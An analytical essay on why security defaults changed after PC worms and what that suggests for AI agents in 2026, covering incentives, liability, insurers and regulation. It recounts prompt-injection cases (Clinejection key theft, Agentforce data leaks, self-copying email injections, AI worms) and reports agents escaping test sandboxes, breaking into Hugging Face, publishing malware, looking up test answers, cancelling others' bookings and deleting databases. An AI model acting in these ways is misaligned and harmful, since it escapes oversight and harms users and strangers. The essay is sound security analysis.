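npm and ClawHub both tightened their rules after attacks, so it is tempting to think that agents will become secure once something bad enough happens to them. On PCs, many bad attacks changed very little. Two worms spread in July 2001. SirCam infected about 2.3 million machines and Code Red about 360,000, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Yet Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012), which looks back on the attacks that changed the company's priorities, names Code Red and leaves out SirCam.

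SirCam came as an email attachment that someone had to open, so it was easy to blame the victims. Code Red broke into web servers without any action by a user, through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Each infected server then scanned for others to infect.

### From Code Red to the Gates memo

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about a month before Code Red appeared, but many companies hadn't installed it. Nimda followed in September 2001, spreading by email and by attacking servers directly, and infected more than 1.3 million machines. Within days, an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises large companies on technology, recommended that businesses hit by both worms start looking for a replacement for IIS. Apache was an obvious choice because it was free and already ran more websites than IIS.

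The cost of these worms is hard to estimate. A widely quoted figure for Code Red is $2.6 billion, but Halstead and Righetti distrust most figures of this kind. One dataset they examined lists two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion, with no method that anyone can check. Many of the figures came from consultancies and news sites that may have benefited from large numbers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two big worms of 2017 cost far less, about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. If those estimates are roughly right, the older totals are probably far too high.

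On January 15, 2002, four months after Nimda, Bill Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time employees. In the memo, reprinted in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he wrote that security now came first and that when it conflicted with new features, "we need to choose security." Gates mentioned the previous year's viruses and the September 11 attacks, but his main argument was commercial. Microsoft was counting on .NET, a new set of products for online business, and customers wouldn't use it if they didn't trust it.

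Schneier (2002), a security expert, couldn't tell whether Gates's memo signaled a real change or was marketing. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

Microsoft followed through. About 7,000 programmers were to stop normal development in February 2002 for security training, according to the USENIX slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, citing the New York Times. The review of existing code then delayed Windows Server 2003.

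But the review covered software that Microsoft hadn't released yet. Windows XP had gone on sale three months before the memo. It included a firewall to block unwanted connections from the network, but Microsoft had left it switched off. XP's owners would have had to buy the next version of Windows to benefit from the new priorities.

### Slammer, Blaster and Service Pack 2

Slammer spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had been available for six months. It infected only about 75,000 machines, but they sent out so much traffic that Bank of America's customers couldn't withdraw money from most of its cash machines.

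That August, Blaster reached ordinary homes. It attacked XP machines directly over the internet and made many of them restart repeatedly. Microsoft later estimated that it had infected at least 8 million computers. eWeek noted that Microsoft had issued the patch in July. By then, in one worm after another, patches had come too late or users had not installed them, which weakened the case for leaving users to install patches themselves.

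Todd Wanke, who ran the project that followed, described its start in a December 2004 interview, *Programming Windows*. The first plan was to ship an update that turned on XP's firewall, which Wanke expected to take three months. Then the team tested existing programs with the firewall on, and the plan "started to get a little bit cloudy." Senior executives met in groups of 30 to 40 people to decide what else to fix. The update, Windows XP Service Pack 2 (SP2), came out in August 2004, a year after Blaster.

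Microsoft's *Here’s why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* says openly that worms had turned it into a much more security-centered release than the company had planned. The main changes were these:

- The firewall was on by default and started before the network connection did. It would have kept Blaster from reaching a home PC.
- Outlook Express, the free email program, blocked risky attachments and stopped downloading the images in messages.
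- Windows switched off a messaging service that spammers had been using.
- Microsoft rebuilt many core files so that they could detect some memory-corruption attacks.
- XP pressed users to turn on automatic updates. Halstead and Righetti cite figures in which the change of default raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent.

The firewall was deliberately permissive. It checked almost no outgoing traffic and trusted every machine on the local network. Microsoft pointed out that people would have turned off a stricter one or called the helpdesk.

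The work was expensive in other ways. Microsoft moved many developers off Longhorn, the next version of Windows, and IT World Canada reported that its first test release would slip from mid-2004 to early 2005. MCPmag's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004) lists what else was late by September:

| Product | Earlier plan | Plan in September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Longhorn for PCs | 2004, then 2005 | 2006 |
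| Longhorn for servers | After the PC version | 2007 |
| First service pack for Windows Server 2003 | More than a year earlier | First half of 2005 |
| Windows Server 2003, 64-bit | 2004 | First half of 2005 |
| Windows Update Services | 2004 | First half of 2005 |

Longhorn became Vista and reached consumers in 2007. It was late partly because of SP2, and partly because Microsoft had planned more than it could build and restarted much of the work in 2004. Still, few companies would delay their main product to improve one they had already sold, and Microsoft didn't charge for SP2.

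SP2 was late too. *Windows XP SP2* (Thurrott, 2004) reported in May 2004 that compatibility problems had pushed the release from midyear to late summer. Meanwhile Sasser, another worm that spread without any action by users, infected between 500,000 and a million machines.

Worms became rarer afterward. Of the 17 major ones in Halstead and Righetti's table, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004 and only 4 in the next 19 years. SP2 was part of the reason, along with better email filters and monthly patches. Criminals were also learning that quiet malware made more money than a worm everyone noticed.

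SP2, the largest security response in the history of the PC, kept strangers' code from getting in over the network. It still let installed programs run with the user's full authority, because the worms that prompted it had exploited a different weakness.

### The Morris worm and the macro viruses

The first big internet worm did much less to change the computers it attacked. In November 1988 a program by Robert Morris, a graduate student, infected over 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, according to the consultancy Eraneos. The attack was obvious because the worm slowed many machines until they were useless.

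Within weeks the US government funded a center to coordinate emergency responses, and a court convicted Morris in 1990. But the worm had exploited several flaws in several programs, on Unix computers from more than one maker. Administrators fixed those flaws and changed little else. PCs got their first widespread hardware defense against memory corruption, the most general of the weaknesses, with SP2, sixteen years after the worm.

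Macro viruses had a slower effect still, although in their case everyone knew whose product was at fault. A *macro* is a small program stored inside a document, for instance to fill in an invoice. Concept, which appeared in 1995, spread through Microsoft Word like this:

1. Someone opened an infected document, and Word automatically ran the macro inside it.
2. The macro copied itself into the template that Word used for other documents.
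3. Documents that the person saved afterward carried a copy, which went to whoever received them.

Concept did little besides show a box with the number 1 in it. Microsoft accidentally shipped it on a CD. In March 1999, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 addresses in each victim's address book. It infected about 100,000 machines, and several large companies had to shut down their email.

Microsoft responded mostly with warnings and settings. Word 97 asked users whether to disable a document's macros. Later versions blocked most macros but eventually added a button to turn them back on, so attackers wrote documents that told readers to click it. From 2016, companies could block macros in files from the internet and prevent employees from overriding the block. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block these macros by default for everyone. It withdrew the change that July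 after complaints, then restored it within weeks, 27 years after Concept appeared.

The default made a difference. Proofpoint, an email security company, found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, though many switched to other file types.

ILOVEYOU struck in May 2000 as a script attached to an email and is said to have infected some 50 million machines. This time, Microsoft released an update about a month later that stopped Outlook, its main email program, from opening attached programs and scripts. Microsoft had the same customers as when Melissa struck about a year earlier, but few businesses depended on emailing programs to each other, while a great many ran their budgets and reports on macros.

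### What the effective attacks had in common

The table compares these cases. The middle columns are judgments, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently.

| Attack | Many people noticed harm | One company to blame | Ready fix that broke little | What changed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | No | Only for single flaws | A response center, in weeks |
| Macro viruses, from 1995 | From 1999 | Yes | No | Warning in about two years, blocking by default in 27 |
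| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Attachment blocking, in a month |
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Gates's memo and a code review, in four to six months |
| Slammer and Blaster, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Firewall on by default, a year after Blaster |

Visible harm seems necessary to force change, but that harm did not depend on the number of infections. Slammer is among the smallest worms in Halstead and Righetti's table, and people remember it because cash machines stopped working. Conficker infected about 10 million machines from 2008, but its operators never used them for a major attack, and most victims probably never knew they were infected.

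Having one company to blame mattered because only a platform's maker can change its defaults. After the Morris worm, no single company could have fixed the problem for everybody.

How easy the fix was seems to explain most of the differences in speed. XP already had a firewall that only needed switching on, although even that broke enough programs that a three-month job took a year. Macro viruses met every other condition on the list, but the lack of a painless fix was enough to delay blocking macros by default for decades.

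The risk of losing customers is the hardest factor to judge. Gartner's advice to replace IIS came four months before the memo, and Gates worried openly about trust. But there is little evidence of how many large customers threatened to leave, and Microsoft continued to dominate the PC market throughout. Customers can also resist security changes, because the companies that wanted safer servers often also needed their macros.

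Repeated attacks also helped force change. Microsoft had announced two security initiatives before the memo, and it took two more worms for the company to change the default on a product it had already sold. When Wanke's project began, the security team expected further attacks.

All this comes from a handful of cases whose outcome was already known, nearly all involving one company. It gives us a checklist of conditions that probably matter, but no way to tell how much of each is enough.

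### Cline's eight hours

The agent incident that looks most like a PC attack happened in February 2026. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers had installed 5 million times, according to its makers. In December 2025 they set up another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that users posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) found that an attacker could hide instructions in a report and, in several steps, get the keys that Cline used to publish new versions.

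The response went like this:

- January 1: Khan reported the problem privately. He followed up three times over the next five weeks and got nothing back except a ticket number.
- February 9: Khan published the findings. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.
- February 10: An anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working keys. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.
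- February 17: Someone used a stolen key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program on npm that also installed OpenClaw. Cline had deleted the wrong key.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company withdrew the release and revoked the right key after about eight hours. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) says some 4,000 users had installed the release by then. That number is plausible, since Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* gives 418,545 downloads for the previous 30 days, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours.

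The damage was small only because the attacker chose to do little. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the altered version didn't start OpenClaw's background service. The same release could have carried one of the password stealers from ClawHub, and its victims would have been developers, many of whom hold keys to other people's software.

The Cline compromise had almost none of the features that made the PC attacks force change. Most people who installed the bad version probably noticed nothing. Blame was hard to place because the attack involved Cline's setup, Anthropic's model, GitHub's automation, npm's keys and OpenClaw. Cline fixed its own project, but the general weakness, an agent that reads strangers' text and can run commands, remained common elsewhere.

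As with Code Red, though, a private warning wasn't enough. Cline took 39 days to act on Khan's report and half an hour to act on his blog post.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Most other cases of prompt injection in 2026 are milder. Researchers find a flaw, and the company fixes it before announcing anything. In September the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for businesses. An attacker could put hidden instructions in a sales inquiry form and get the agent to hand over customer data without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by August 19, more than a month before the disclosure.

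Criminals are interested too, and were developing tools for hidden injections by August, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that hacked agents will become the main way attackers get into companies. Bugcrowd sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

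Fixing flaws before attackers find them is good for users, but it means nobody outside the industry feels much pressure. Vendors have made some changes anyway. The Hacker News reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, a model that finds injections, failed one benchmark of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. That improvement came from automated testing, without a public disaster beforehand.

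### When the laboratories' own agents got out

The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 had no outside attacker. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested on their hacking skills had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days before defenders contained them.

That led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to CoSAI (2026), an industry group for AI security. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had found incidents too. In one, its Mythos 5 model had published a password-stealing software package, which ran on 15 outside systems within an hour. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations noticed at the time.

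More reports followed. The UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up the answers, and Meta reported a breakout as well. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had gathered public data from two US government agencies in ways the company hadn't intended, in one case using login details the agents had found online. Related activity went back to March.

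Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that the security specialists it interviewed weren't surprised by the escapes. One said his company's prototype had wandered onto other people's networks in 2019. But they were surprised that the laboratories hadn't been watching closely enough to notice.

So far the response has been limited. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, saying it couldn't yet control the model's hacking abilities, but a version was public by November. Anthropic said that monitoring its tests as they ran would have caught the problem sooner. CoSAI points out that Anthropic had planned but not yet put in place several relevant protections, such as limiting agents to a list of approved internet addresses. Anthropic aims to have an automated system that detects most sophisticated cyberattacks that use Claude by January 2027.

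It was clear who was responsible in these cases, and most of those responsible reported themselves. But outsiders suffered little visible harm, and the agents were being tested, often with safeguards turned off or with unusual tools. An office worker who uses Claude or ChatGPT had no reason to switch products. The incidents will probably improve how laboratories run tests more than they improve the default settings in their products.

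CoSAI mentions a more everyday case from Australia. A consumer's agent was trying to book a gym class, found that the gym's system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and canceled a stranger's. A sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent was allowed to use the booking system.

### Has an agent worm spread?

A worm is the attack most likely to resemble Blaster, because it could harm very many people in one day. People use "AI worm" to mean two different things.

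The first is an injection that copies itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red came up with one on June 27, 2026. In OpenAI's example, an agent has to answer an email that contains hidden instructions to include the entire original message in its reply. The reply then carries those instructions to the next person, and if that person's agent reads it, the same thing can happen again. Other versions had the agent delete a folder of reports or remove a security check before passing the injection on.

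OpenAI published the finding 90 days later and began training its models against this kind of copying. It all happened in simulation, and the published examples show one agent making a copy, with no chain of agents infecting each other.

The second kind is ordinary malware with a language model inside it. In June, researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere announced that they had built a worm of this kind. *Import AI 467* (Clark) explains that it runs a freely available model on the graphics processors of the machines it captures. The model works out how to break into the next machine. An older worm like Blaster had only one way in, so a single patch stopped it, whereas this one can look for others. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the team kept it inside an isolated virtual network. According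 to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), Anthropic described a program in October that could divide itself among 15 Android TV boxes, using a little of each one's computing power.

As of early December 2026, no agent worm of either kind is publicly known to have spread in the wild. The Cline release installed an agent on thousands of machines, but that agent didn't infect anyone else. A fast-spreading worm would have been hard to miss, though a slow, stealthy one could have escaped notice.

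A rough calculation may explain why the self-copying injection hasn't spread widely. Suppose each hijacked agent sends *m* messages, a share *s* of the recipients have an agent that reads and sends mail, and each of those agents copies the injection with probability *p*. Each hijacked agent produces *m* × *s* × *p* new ones, and the worm grows only if that product is above 1.

Suppose a worm sent 50 messages from each infected agent, as Melissa did from each infected computer, and agents followed 2 percent of them, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 followed unrevised injections in *BrowseSafe++*. Each infected agent would then infect an average of 50 × *s* × 0.02 others, where *s* is the share of recipients who have such an agent. That number reaches 1 only if every recipient has one. If people ran a weaker model that followed half of the injections, the worm would grow once more than 4 percent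 of recipients had one.

These numbers are only illustrative. An agent can send far more than 50 messages, attackers can refine an injection before they release it, and in some offices everyone will use the same agent. But the numbers show that training a model to resist most injections could protect quite well against a worm, even though it protects poorly against a thief who can keep trying.

### What a Blaster for agents could change

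If a mass attack did come, the PC record suggests that the outcome would depend on which weakness it used.

| Weakness | Ready fix | What the fix would break | Closest PC case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands with full user authority | Turn on the existing sandbox | Some tools and add-ons | XP's firewall |
| Malicious skill from an open marketplace | Allow only reviewed skills by default | Unreviewed skills, unless users make exceptions | Outlook's attachment blocking |
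| Agent misuses email or files it is allowed to use | Stop it from sending after it has read strangers' text | Much of what people use it for | Office macros |

The sandboxes in OpenClaw and Claude Code are off by default, as Windows XP's firewall was before the Blaster worm. If a worm erased the files of users who hadn't turned their sandbox on, the makers would have a strong reason to change the default, and they could ship the update in days.

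The accountant's agent that mails client tax numbers to a thief presents the same problem as spreadsheet macros, because the attack uses a feature that customers rely on. Its maker could stop the attack now by forbidding the agent to send mail after reading any, but even the customers most worried about theft would quickly complain. More selective designs such as CaMeL and FIDES still make agents somewhat less useful. Until that loss shrinks, even a very public disaster may lead only to more warnings and filters for this kind of attack.

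## Who pays for insecure software, and who profits from securing it

In the early 1990s, US banks spent less on cash-machine security than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, yet they had much less fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In the other three countries the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), drew a general rule from this. Expect problems wherever the people who could protect a system aren't the ones who suffer when it fails. (Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, had no part in the 1972 Air Force study.)

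### Why vendors shipped first

PC software fit that rule well because much of the harm fell on other people, a cost that economists call an *externality*. Someone who would happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own PC would hardly spend $1 to stop that PC from being used to attack Amazon.

Buyers also couldn't judge how secure software was. Ross Anderson explains the effect with a borrowed example about used cars. A market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers can see a product's features but can't tell whether it has security flaws, so a vendor who spends money on security has trouble charging for it.

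The third problem was that vendors were racing to dominate their markets. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and is expensive to switch away from. Markets like this tend to end up with one big winner, so being early is worth a great deal. Ross Anderson called shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 "perfectly rational behaviour". To win, a vendor also had to attract developers, whose programs would attract users, and compulsory security would have made those developers' work harder.

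### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a company can release a program now without a sandbox, or in six months with one. The six-month figure is invented to illustrate the decision.

- Releasing now wins 1 million customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Each is worth $100 in profit, or $100 million in all.
- The program will have 10 million customers. Attackers hit 500,000 of them, who lose $400 each. That is $200 million, and the company pays none of it.
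- Of the victims, 50,000 stop using the program, which costs the company $5 million.
- Adding the sandbox later costs $30 million more than building it in from the start.

The company gains $65 million (100 − 0 − 5 − 30) by shipping first, while its customers lose $200 million. The table changes one quantity at a time and shows amounts in millions of dollars.

| Case | Lead | Victims' losses the company pays | Lost customers | Extra cost of fixing later | Gain from shipping first |
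|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 5 | 30 | **+65** |
| Company pays half the victims' losses | 100 | 100 | 5 | 30 | **−35** |
| A tenth of all customers leave | 100 | 0 | 100 | 30 | **−30** |
| Fixing later costs four times as much | 100 | 0 | 5 | 120 | **−25** |
| The market is already won | 20 | 0 | 5 | 30 | **−15** |

Fixing the software before shipping it becomes the more profitable choice once the company has to pay about a third of the victims' losses, or once the extra cost of fixing it later passes $95 million. Losing customers would have the same effect only if more than 700,000 left. There are only 500,000 victims, so customers who weren't attacked would also have to hear about the problem and leave. This helps explain why attacks that nobody notices change so little.

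### What reversed the choice in practice

When Gates wrote his security memo in 2002, Windows already ran on more than nine in ten PCs, so another six months' lead in that market was worth little. Microsoft wanted to grow in servers and business software, where customers had alternatives and complained loudly. Companies objected, for example, that they couldn't keep up with irregular security patches, and in October 2003 Microsoft switched to monthly releases.

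Dominance can also make a company lazy. After beating Netscape, Internet Explorer had over 90 percent of the browser market. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and then no major new version for five years. In June 2004 the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers among the ways to avoid an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were using. Firefox 1.0 came out that November, and the following February Gates announced a new version of Internet Explorer at a security conference.

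Competition made browsers more secure because they were free and took minutes to replace. Users also got better information about which browsers were secure. Starting in 2007, a contest called Pwn2Own paid researchers to break into computers and browsers in public, and nobody broke into Chrome in the 2009, 2010 or 2011 contests.

Apple and Google also had reason to secure their phones because their stores earn a commission of $1.50 to $3 on a $10 purchase, and they lose sales commissions when customers are afraid to install apps. Microsoft earned nothing when a Windows user bought another company's program. Apple also profits from the control itself, because the rules that keep malware off iPhones have kept rival stores off them too. An expert hired by Epic calculated that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 percent, which Apple disputed.

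It's hard to say how much the commission contributed to security, since outside apps, the sandbox and the commission all came to the iPhone at the same time. The commission also rewards Apple for only some kinds of protection. Apple still collects it when an app tricks people into an overpriced subscription, at least until they ask for refunds.

### When an agent spends or speaks for someone

An agent asked to plan a family vacation for $5,000 might book nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that the user authorized every payment and every business delivered what the agent ordered. The user's instructions may have been vague, the model may have misread them, or the airline's own agent may have persuaded the user's agent to accept worse terms. No rule yet determines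 which of them should pay.

In practice, the user usually pays for insecure software. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, banks treat an agent's mistaken purchase as authorized, and American Express is the only card company that covers such mistakes. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance.

OpenAI has been fairly cautious with its payment product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never gets the real card details, that every purchase requires a security check, and that existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. But *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman thinks this is inevitable, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes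 checkout faster. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. A commission would give it the same reason to make buying safe that a phone's app store has, but also a reason to steer users toward businesses that pay.

An agent's messages can also harm people other than its user. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes a man in Toronto who drove to an apartment building with his wife and daughter to buy a used keyboard. Meta's agent Muse, which was handling the seller's messages, had accepted his offer, sent him the address and told him the seller was there. The seller wasn't home and knew nothing about it. He had let Muse deal with buyers, but says he never authorized it to accept a lower price or to decide when to give out his address. The buyer lost an afternoon, and he had never agreed to deal with an agent.

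AI companies' contracts leave most such losses with customers. Their terms usually offer the service "as is" and cap the company's liability, according to The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026). When a risk is holding back sales, vendors do offer *indemnities*, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. Those promises don't cover the losses when an agent emails a client's tax numbers to a thief.

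The Frontier Model Forum, the AI laboratories' industry group, takes a similar position. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers, outside services and users. That's accurate, since users decide which accounts to connect, but each of the five has a reason to leave the expensive part to the others. In terms of the worked example, the vendor still bears almost none of the victims' losses.

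Card companies, by contrast, often have to refund fraud, and they have moved quickly. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections. In November, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that American Express told customers that agents using their passwords to log in might lose access.

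American Express is also building a system that checks each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays (Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026)). So the one card company that covers agents' mistakes is also trying to prevent them, as American banks did with their cash machines. Banks also want to control how their customers pay, so preventing fraud probably isn't their only motive. I still expect protections for payments to arrive sooner than protections for email, where no company has to refund the victim.

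### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

According to Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a coding agent deleted production databases at the company PocketOS in April 2026. Cases like this are difficult for insurers because most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do damage with access the company deliberately gave it (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). The insurer AXA XL has described four kinds of AI loss but has not publicly said which policy would cover each (Hinton, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, 2026).

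AI exclusions are spreading, mostly outside cyber insurance. Since January, insurers have been able to add a standard generative-AI exclusion to general liability policies, which cover harm a business does to others. By mid-2026 there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, though not all have applied the exclusions.

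Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording rather than adding exclusions. However, Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases where a single model's failure hits many customers at once, or where an agent working as designed makes an expensive decision.

Insurers can improve security when they know what to require. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many of them refused to cover companies that didn't use multifactor login. Insurers have no equally settled list of requirements for agents. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would have helped with only 28. One of her examples is a fabricated legal citation, which involves no break-in, so the count is weak evidence about hijacked agents. But her explanation,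 that a login check establishes who someone is and not whether an agent's decision was within its authority, applies to hijacked agents too.

Insurers might also help with the used-car problem. Ross Anderson thought security evaluations worked better when the party relying on them did the testing. Vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators tend to look for the easiest one. An insurer has good reason to be strict because it has to pay claims. If it charged more to cover one agent than another, buyers would learn which one it considers riskier, which they can't judge for themselves. Insurers need claims data to set those prices, and they have very little so far.

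### Agent security as a product

Microsoft makes money from the problem by selling Agent 365, a service launched in May 2026. It gives a company one list of the agents it uses, including some that employees installed without asking. Security staff can restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee who runs it. Microsoft (2026) reports that customers had registered more than 50 million agents by November, though registered agents are not necessarily restricted.

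Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) sorts Microsoft's November announcements into features that work with existing plans and features that require Copilot, Agent 365 or the E7 plan. Selling security this way gives Microsoft a strong reason to keep improving it, but also a reason to reserve the best parts for paying customers.

Ross Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who asked in 1849 why railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but railways left them off so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. Microsoft charges companies to oversee their agents, but it hasn't withheld basic protection in the same way, since any Windows developer can use its containers.

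Home users would have little use for an administrator's control panel anyway. They need safe defaults, which came late on PCs. Most home users got file permissions eight years after NT first offered them, and default macro blocking six years after companies could turn blocking on.

Consumers fared better with antivirus software. Microsoft began selling OneCare, a security subscription, for about $50 a year in 2006, replaced it with a free program in 2009, and built antivirus into Windows 8 in 2012. People who use an agent in the cloud are also better off than home users were in the 1990s, because the vendor isolates the agent from their computer whether or not they pay for security. People who install an agent on their own PC are the most likely to be left with weaker security.

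Agent 365 may also help Microsoft keep customers. It gives agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others an identity in Microsoft's directory, and a company that manages thousands of agents this way will find it expensive to leave. Microsoft's Passport service, from around 2000, let people log in to many websites through Microsoft's servers, and Ross Anderson thought its real purpose was to control the market. Agent identities are more useful than that comparison suggests, because a company can't revoke an agent's access if it can't tell the agent from its user.

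### Do agent vendors have better motives?

There's a good case that OpenAI and Anthropic have more incentive to secure their products than Microsoft did, and are better able to do it. Microsoft typically got paid once, when someone bought a PC, and it couldn't see most attacks or make people install patches. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own servers, so they can watch for attacks and change a model for everyone within days. Their customers also pay monthly, so a $20-a-month subscriber who cancels after a security scare reduces revenue by $240 a year.

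The record so far partly supports this. OpenAI made its models much harder to hijack without waiting for a disaster, and Claude Code got its sandbox within eight months.

But in the worked example, central updates make shipping first more profitable. If they cut the extra cost of fixing later from $30 million to $5 million, the gain from shipping first rises from $65 million to $90 million. A vendor that can repair a product quickly has less reason to wait until it's safe. Quick repairs should also mean fewer victims. Agents will therefore probably keep arriving with weak protection but improve much faster than Windows did.

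Central updates also reach only the systems the vendor runs. OpenAI can retrain its model, but it can't update an MCP server run by someone else or a copy of OpenClaw that runs on an open model.

Monthly payments can even discourage vendors from adding security, because far more customers will have a task blocked than will have money stolen. Suppose a strict limit on what an agent can do annoys 3 in 100 customers enough to cancel, while thefts drive away 1 in 100. A vendor with a million subscribers at $240 a year would lose $7.2 million by adding the limit and $2.4 million by leaving it out. If the vendor also had to reimburse customers for more than $4.8 million a year in thefts, adding the limit would be cheaper.

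## Laws and standards that could force the pace

In the worked example, a vendor stops gaining from insecure software once it has to pay for about a third of its victims' losses. From roughly 1995 to 2015, while PCs were becoming safer, hardly any law made software companies pay for such losses or regulated how they built their products. Laws did affect security in narrower ways, and some of them have counterparts for agents.

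### What the law did for PC security

Customers who lost money to faulty software usually couldn't recover much, because the license they had accepted ruled it out. Mortenson, a construction company, prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 Washington State's highest court upheld the license, which limited Timberline's liability to the price of the program. Microsoft's license for Windows XP set the limit at what the customer had paid or $5, whichever was more.

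The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against deception. In August 2002 it reached a settlement with Microsoft over Passport, Microsoft's login service. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Microsoft kept a record of each user's sign-ins for a limited time, despite claiming to collect no personal information beyond what its privacy policy described. The settlement required Microsoft to run a security program and have outsiders certify that it worked. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*, Microsoft paid no fine but faced audits every two years for 20 years, and penalties of $11,000 per violation per day if it broke the order.

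The order came seven months after Gates's memo and covered Passport, an online service, so it explains little about Windows. It also wasn't very strict. In 2003 researchers found that attackers could reset other people's Passport passwords, but FTC staff reviewed the case and found no evidence that Microsoft had failed to maintain a reasonable security program.

A later FTC case dealt more directly with product design. In 2013 the phone maker HTC settled charges that it had undermined Android's permissions. For instance, some of HTC's own apps had permission to use the microphone and let apps without that permission use it through them, which made HTC's apps confused deputies. The settlement required HTC to release patches.

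Starting with California in 2003, US states made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Most of these laws exempted encrypted data, which gave companies a reason to encrypt their laptops. But the duty fell on the company that lost the data, so Microsoft didn't have to notify anyone when a thief got in through a flaw in Windows.

Government purchasing rules did more for PC security than other laws or standards. In 2007 the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt one standard configuration of Windows XP and Vista by February 2008, under which ordinary employees couldn't work as administrators. Agencies also had to buy software that ran without administrator rights, which gave software companies a large customer to lose if their programs still needed them. Microsoft had already built User Account Control, so the rule helped spread an existing protection.

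The historical claim is therefore mostly right. No law made Microsoft turn on the firewall or Apple build a sandbox, but a big buyer could require an available protection on its own machines.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

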